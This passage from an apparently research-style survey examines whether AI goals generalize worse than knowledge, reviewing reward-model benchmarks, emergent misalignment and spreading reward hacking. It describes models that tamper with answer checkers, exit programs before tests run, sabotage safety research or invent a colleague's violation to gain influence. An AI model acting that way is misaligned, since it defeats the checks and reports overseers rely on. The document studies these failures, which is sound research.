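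A deployed chatbot resembles a frozen Dreamer agent in that errors in the reward model affect its behavior only through training. The main exception is best-of-N sampling, in which the system generates several answers and returns the one the reward model scores highest. This is similar to how PlaNet's planner uses its reward head to choose actions.

Of the three components, the dynamics model has the least exact counterpart in a language model. A pretrained network predicts what a writer would write next, and after fine-tuning the same output layer determines what the chatbot says. If a chatbot tells a user that a poisonous plant is safe to eat, the high probability of the word "safe" could come from a false belief about the plant or from training that rewarded pleasing answers. Next-token error can't distinguish the two, so an experimenter has to measure the model's knowledge another way,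 such as with factual tests or probes.

In a language model, knowledge and conduct also depend on the same weights. Dreamer 4 trains its policy with the video model frozen, but developers who fine-tune a whole language model change all its weights at once. Anyone who reports a change in the model's goals therefore needs tests of its abilities from before and after fine-tuning.

Language models have a larger imbalance in training data than any of the agents discussed so far. A comparison between two answers carries at most one bit of information. The reward models studied in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (Puri and Prakash, 2026) learned from 26 million preference pairs, and those comparisons carry at most about 3 megabytes. Pretraining text for a large model runs to trillions of tokens.

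This count exaggerates the reward model's disadvantage, because that model starts from a pretrained network. A game-playing agent has to learn from the rewards themselves that collecting coins is rewarded. A language model has already been trained on many complaints, apologies, court judgments and advice columns, so it can predict that tenants would resent a landlord who opens their post. Millidge's optimism and Kumar's pointer argument both depend on this prior knowledge.

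Some recent agents do combine a language model with explicit parts. In *Vision-Language Agents Can Learn in Their Own Latent Worlds*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) froze a pretrained network with 3 billion parameters that reads images and text. They added one small set of trainable weights for predicting the next internal state and another for choosing actions, along with a reward predictor and a critic. The agent's success rate averaged 38 per cent across five visual environments, compared with 18 per cent for the same network trained with PPO alone. Li and colleagues do not report separate errors for the parts under a shift, but adding a control head would give their agent every part that the coin and gem test needs.

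### Knowing what people value and acting on it

A language model could predict people's moral judgements accurately and still act against them, just as a con artist may understand very well what his victims care about. An experimenter can test knowledge and behaviour separately by asking the model whether it is wrong to hide a software fault from a customer, then giving it a task where hiding the fault would help it succeed. If the model answers correctly but hides the fault, it knows the moral judgement but isn't disposed to act on it. If it hides the fault and also answers the question wrongly, it may have failed because it lacked that knowledge.

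*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) gives some evidence that learned goals and world knowledge can separate. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, on risky financial advice. The share of misaligned answers rose from 0 to 40.7 per cent, and the model's score on an honesty test fell from 56.3 to 46.2 per cent. They then shifted its internal activations along a direction for honesty extracted from the model before fine-tuning. Two versions of this method raised the honesty score to 79.4 and 74.6 per cent and reduced misaligned answers to 24.2 and 20.8 per cent.

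A direction taken from the old model would probably not work if fine-tuning had erased or rearranged the network's representations of honesty, so the result suggests that the model kept the relevant knowledge while its behavior changed. But the recovery was only partial, and the experiment did not test the model's moral knowledge directly.

If a language model goes beyond what its developers authorized, a test of its behavior alone can't show whether it misjudged the limits of its authority or understood them correctly and overstepped them anyway.

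Bad conduct can also arise in at least three ways, only one of which is the pattern that the thesis describes:

- The training signal rewarded the right thing, but the learned goal stops matching it in new conditions. This is a goal generalizing badly.
- Training instilled an unintended goal, and the model pursues it consistently far from the training data. The result may be dangerous, but a goal has generalized well.
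- The reward itself was wrong, and the model learned what it paid for. A perfect predictor of that reward would make the same mistakes.

### Reward models outside their training data

Reward models are the closest thing to a reward head in language-model training, and researchers have tested them widely. Their accuracy is the share of answer pairs in which they score the better answer higher, so random guessing gives 50 per cent.

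The best reward models do well on standard benchmarks. *RightDiff* (2026) introduces a reward model that writes out the differences between two answers before judging them. It averages 81.1 per cent over two common benchmarks, against 79.6 for the strongest proprietary model in the comparison. *RightDiff* also notes that other strong reward models often gain accuracy in mathematics but lose it in conversation or safety.

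Reward models agree less well with real users. *DualEval* (2026) compares two reward models with the choices of human users on 120 mathematics pairs and 195 coding pairs. The publicly available model picked the human winner in 70.8 per cent of the mathematics pairs but only 57.3 per cent of the coding pairs. The proprietary model did so in 87.5 and 73.9 per cent. Both were weaker on coding, but agreement also depended considerably on the reward model.

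In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) tested whether reward models adapt when users want different things. For each of 1,097 tasks, they generated four answers in different styles, then wrote a prompt for each answer that made it the most suitable of the four. For example, a request for a precise legal definition of armed robbery calls for a different answer from a request to explain it to teenagers. The highest scores among 24 reward models were 69.97 per cent for choosing the right answer from a pair and 49.27 per cent for choosing it from all four, where guessing would give 25 per cent.

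These models had learned mostly from data that treats one answer as better for everybody. A low score may mean that the reward model correctly learned a general preference but was tested against a different standard. The Meta-World experiments had a similar problem, because the reward changed between training and testing. But Zhou and Li's prompts state what the user wants, so a model that had learned to reward whatever suits the user would have had enough information.

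Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, moved reward models between datasets that are supposed to measure the same quality, such as helpfulness. They trained a small "teacher" model on human preferences, used it to label new pairs, and trained a larger "student" on those labels. One student, trained on a dataset about harmlessness, beat its teacher by 1.48 points on that dataset but by only 0.52 points on another. Penalizing students for drifting from their pretrained internal representations often helped. For students trained on one helpfulness dataset, the penalty raised their lead over their teachers on a second from 0.60 to 4.41 points. Even with the penalty, one student did 2.61 points worse than its teacher on an unfamiliar dataset.

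This is the closest example in these studies of a goal generalizing badly, but two other causes could contribute. The datasets differ in their annotators and labelling rules, so the correct answer may change between them. And if the penalty helps because it preserves what the network learned in pretraining, part of the failure is damage to shared knowledge.

Changes in wording alone can also reduce accuracy. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) cites an experiment in which accuracy fell from 72.3 to 65.69 per cent when researchers replaced some words in the answers with random ones. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of getting a reward from the same language model. An explicit reward model computes the score with a small added head, while an implicit one calculates it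 from the probabilities the language model gives to the answer's tokens. Both can learn from the same data with the same loss, but implicit models tend to generalize worse, especially under distribution shift.

Razin and colleagues' result poses a problem for the strong thesis. Both kinds of reward model learn the same preferences, so the difference in how they generalize comes from their design, not from the fact that they are learning a goal. The thesis also requires a comparison with how much accuracy the same network loses on an equally difficult factual task under the same shift, which none of these studies reports. Even an accurate reward model may not make a chatbot behave well, since *RewardBench 2* (2025) concludes that benchmark accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for successful training with a reward model.

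### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding requests paired with insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence as a quick way to make money. They called this effect emergent misalignment. It looks like the reverse of a goal that fails to generalize, since training on a narrow task changed the model's behavior well beyond that task.

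Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured the effect in eight open models, each fine-tuned on 13 datasets. They used 3,202 test items covering eight kinds of behaviour, including deception, flattery and dangerous content, and left out items on the same subject as the fine-tuning data. For each behaviour they compared the rate $r$ before fine-tuning with the rate $r'$ afterwards, as a share of the room left for it to get worse:

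$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}$$

A rise in deception from 60 to 80 per cent gives $\Delta = 0.2/0.4 = 0.5$. The average shift ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Matched models trained on the same prompts with good answers barely shifted, so the harmful content of the answers caused the change.

Ministral's scores on tests of general ability also fell by 6.7 percentage points, so some of its bad answers may reflect lost knowledge, especially where the test counts false statements as misaligned. The near-zero result for Qwen3.8 may also have a technical cause, because the fine-tuning method reached only part of that model's unusual architecture. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, so the ranking could change with new training runs.

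Reward models can change in the same way. Puri and Prakash fine-tuned two of them on 1,000 pairs of medical or financial advice in which the harmful answer was labelled as better, then tested them on 799 new pairs from eight fields, such as law, sport and home safety. Before fine-tuning, the reward model built on Llama never scored the harmful answer higher. It did so in 87.6 per cent of pairs after fine-tuning on the medical data, and in 97.6 per cent after fine-tuning on the financial data. A control model, trained to prefer the politer of two sound medical answers, scored the harmful answer higher in 9.5 per cent of pairs.

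It kept most of its other abilities. The two altered versions scored 4.8 and 5.3 points below the original's 83.8 on the RewardBench 2 benchmark, and still scored between 85 and 90 per cent on the safety part. A developer who checked only the benchmark could miss the change. The new preference was also weaker on data less like the training data. On answer pairs built from Betley and colleagues' eight open-ended questions, the two versions scored the harmful answer higher in only 16.9 and 36.9 per cent of cases.

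Puri and Prakash traced the reversal to the shared network. The head that outputs the score hardly changed in training, so examining its weights alone would have revealed almost nothing wrong. Fine-tuning moved the internal representations of sound and harmful answers closer together, including in the politeness control. In the harmful versions, it also turned the representations of harmful answers toward the direction that the head scores highly.

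The corresponding language models were also trained on the same pairs. The Llama version rated the harmful answer as more probable in 24.8 per cent of pairs before training and in at most 71.2 per cent afterwards. Models trained by direct preference optimization, which uses the pairs without a separate reward model, ranked harmful advice above sound advice but gave no misaligned answers in 800 attempts at the open-ended questions.

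Other work questions how robust the effect is. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o, then compared 12 open models fine-tuned on insecure code with versions trained on secure code. Only two, each with more than 200 billion parameters, became more misaligned in both training runs. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relation between model size and misalignment, but they also used bad advice as training data, which tends to have a stronger effect than insecure code. In Schreiber and Goldstein's runs, the models had learned on average 93 per cent of the coding task before the broader misalignment appeared, so stopping early often prevented it. They add that Betley and colleagues' best-known figure, 20 per cent misaligned answers, came from eight questions chosen after the fact, while 48 questions fixed in advance gave 6 per cent.

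*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that differences in response length explained most of misaligned models' apparent recovery after a few good examples. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports lower alignment after insecure-code training in all four large models tested, and *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) finds emergent misalignment after training on incorrect advice as well as on code. The effect is real in some models, but its size depends heavily on the data and the test.

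Emergent misalignment, whatever its size, is mainly a case of a wrong goal, or at least a wrong disposition, generalizing well. The models learned what the experimenters put into the harmful examples and extended it to other subjects. This doesn't show a fixed goal failing under a distribution shift, because the fine-tuning changed the model between the two measurements. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's activations before the narrow fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. How a new disposition spreads therefore seems to depend partly on what the network has already learned, which makes it still harder to treat knowledge and goals as separate parts.

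### Reward hacking that spreads

Researchers deliberately chose the harmful examples in the experiments on bad advice, but a model can also learn a bad lesson from an ordinary but faulty reward. Reward hacking means earning the reward without doing the intended task, for example by making a program exit before any test can run. MacDiarmid and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model that learned to do this in reinforcement learning also began to sabotage safety research.

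*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reproduced the spread from cheating to other misbehavior with Llama-3.3-70B. The model received 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so that an honest solution would fail, and a prompt that described the available tricks. In runs where the model learned to cheat, it ended up cheating almost every time. It also scored worse on tests unrelated to programming, including one where it could invent a violation by a colleague to gain influence. Runs that never learned to cheat showed no such decline. Telling the model in the training prompt that cheating was acceptable in this case largely prevented the spread, although another group the paper cites found no such benefit.

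They then tried to install that belief before the reinforcement learning by training the model on about 56,000 invented documents that said reward hacking helps developers find faults. The model came to describe reward hacking favourably and defended it in debate. But after learning to cheat, it was more misaligned than models trained without the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 across runs compared with 0.25 to 0.36. The model's stated belief did not determine how its behaviour generalized. Documents that linked cheating to particular ethical views, a new association for the model, did lead to those views after the same training. Jose and Stastny suggest that their method can add an association but struggles to override an existing one.

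*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and Tafveez, 2026) separates the faulty reward from the true one by design. The model can either solve an arithmetic problem or tamper with the program that checks the answer. It learned to tamper even when only 1 per cent of the fine-tuning examples showed tampering, and later reinforcement learning amplified the habit and spread it to other kinds of task.

In these cases, the model accurately learned a flawed reward on the training tasks. A reward head fitted to the number of passed tests could predict every reward correctly, so comparing the components' errors would reveal no problem. The disposition then spread to other tasks, again generalizing further than anyone intended.

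### The weak-to-strong experiments

One older result looks like direct support for the thesis, because it compares preferences with other subjects. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), a study from OpenAI, asked whether a strong model can learn well from a weaker model's imperfect labels. Its measure is the performance gap recovered:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak teacher}}{\text{strong model trained on true labels} - \text{weak teacher}}$$

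If the teacher scores 60 per cent, the student 70, and a strong model trained on true labels 80, the student has recovered half the gap. *Explanation, Debate, Align* (2024), which uses the same three kinds of task, reports that the largest students often recovered more than 50 per cent of the gap on language tasks but rarely more than 20 per cent on predicting human preferences.

The labels in the experiment contain errors, but conditions do not change between training and testing. A student that recovers little of the gap has mostly reproduced its teacher's mistakes, so this is closer to learning a flawed reward faithfully than to generalizing a goal badly. Students had difficulty with chess puzzles as well as preferences. On the puzzles, larger students recovered less of the gap from the same teacher, even though the best move is a fact about the game.

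The weakness could be partly repaired without better labels. In the 2023 study, the student learned more from the weak teacher's labels after the researchers first trained it to predict the text of the preference data. They intended this training to make the relevant concept more prominent in the student's representations, and the result fits the view that the student already had the knowledge and the labels were needed to elicit it. The recovered gap needs careful interpretation, because it divides the student's gain by the difference in accuracy between the teacher and the strong model. Le and colleagues report a value of 1,537.5 per cent in one case, which can arise only when that difference is tiny.

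### Recovering a world model without a dynamics head

Testing a language model part by part would be easier if an experimenter could extract its knowledge of events from its behaviour. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that this is possible for certain agents. These agents receive a goal, which can be a sequence of up to $n$ steps or a choice between such sequences, and act to reach it. They may be imperfect, but their chance of success must always be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

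The method offers the agent either-or goals and observes which option it takes. In a simplified version, suppose an experimenter wants to know how often a lever opens a door. The agent can succeed by pulling the lever 50 times and seeing the door open more than $k$ times, or by pulling it 50 times and seeing it open at most $k$ times. Its first move commits it to one option. If it switches from the first option to the second when $k$ passes 35, it is acting as though the lever works about 70 per cent of the time. Repeating this for every state and action gives a complete transition model $\hat p$, with an error of at most

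$$\left|\hat p(s'|s,a) - p(s'|s,a)\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

where $p$ on the right is the true probability. With $p = 0.5$, $\delta = 0.1$ and goals of 50 steps, the limit is about 0.11, and with 500 steps it is about 0.03. For a rare event with $p = 0.01$, the limit at 50 steps is about 0.02, twice the probability itself, so a capable agent may still be badly wrong about rare events. Richens and colleagues also prove that nothing comparable holds for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Such an agent can be optimal without its behaviour revealing any transition probability.

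They tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the recovered model was still accurate on average and improved as the agents mastered longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to agents that see only part of their world. It also shows that if every state looks the same to the agent, the agent's behaviour may not depend on the transition probabilities, which then cannot be recovered from it.

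Language models accept goals in words, so an experimenter could pose such choices to them, but the method assumes that the agent pursues the stated goal. If the agent in the lever example habitually chooses the first option whatever the instructions, the calculated success rate of the lever will be close to 100%. This mistakes an error in what the agent pursues for an error in what it knows, which a part-by-part test has to avoid. Inverse reinforcement learning does the reverse, inferring a goal from behaviour and a known model of the world. An experimenter who knows neither the agent's goal nor its beliefs can't recover both from the same choices without further assumptions.

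A partial test is still possible. An experimenter could find instructions that the model demonstrably follows under the new conditions, use them to recover its transition model, and compare that with the environment's actual transitions. The experimenter could then study the model's goals by giving it open-ended instructions and recording what it does, much as Brown and Young recorded which of two objects their agents reached first. This would give separate evidence about knowledge and goals without explicit heads, but only in environments small enough to specify completely.

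The theorem also lends some support to one half of Soares's argument. Any two agents that achieve many long goals in the same environment must both encode its transitions accurately, but the theorem does not constrain what either pursues when nobody assigns a goal. It also only covers new goals in a fixed environment. Richens and colleagues point out that adapting to a changed environment requires strictly more knowledge, including which variables cause which. An agent that achieves many long goals in its training environment may therefore still have a dynamics model that fails when the environment changes.
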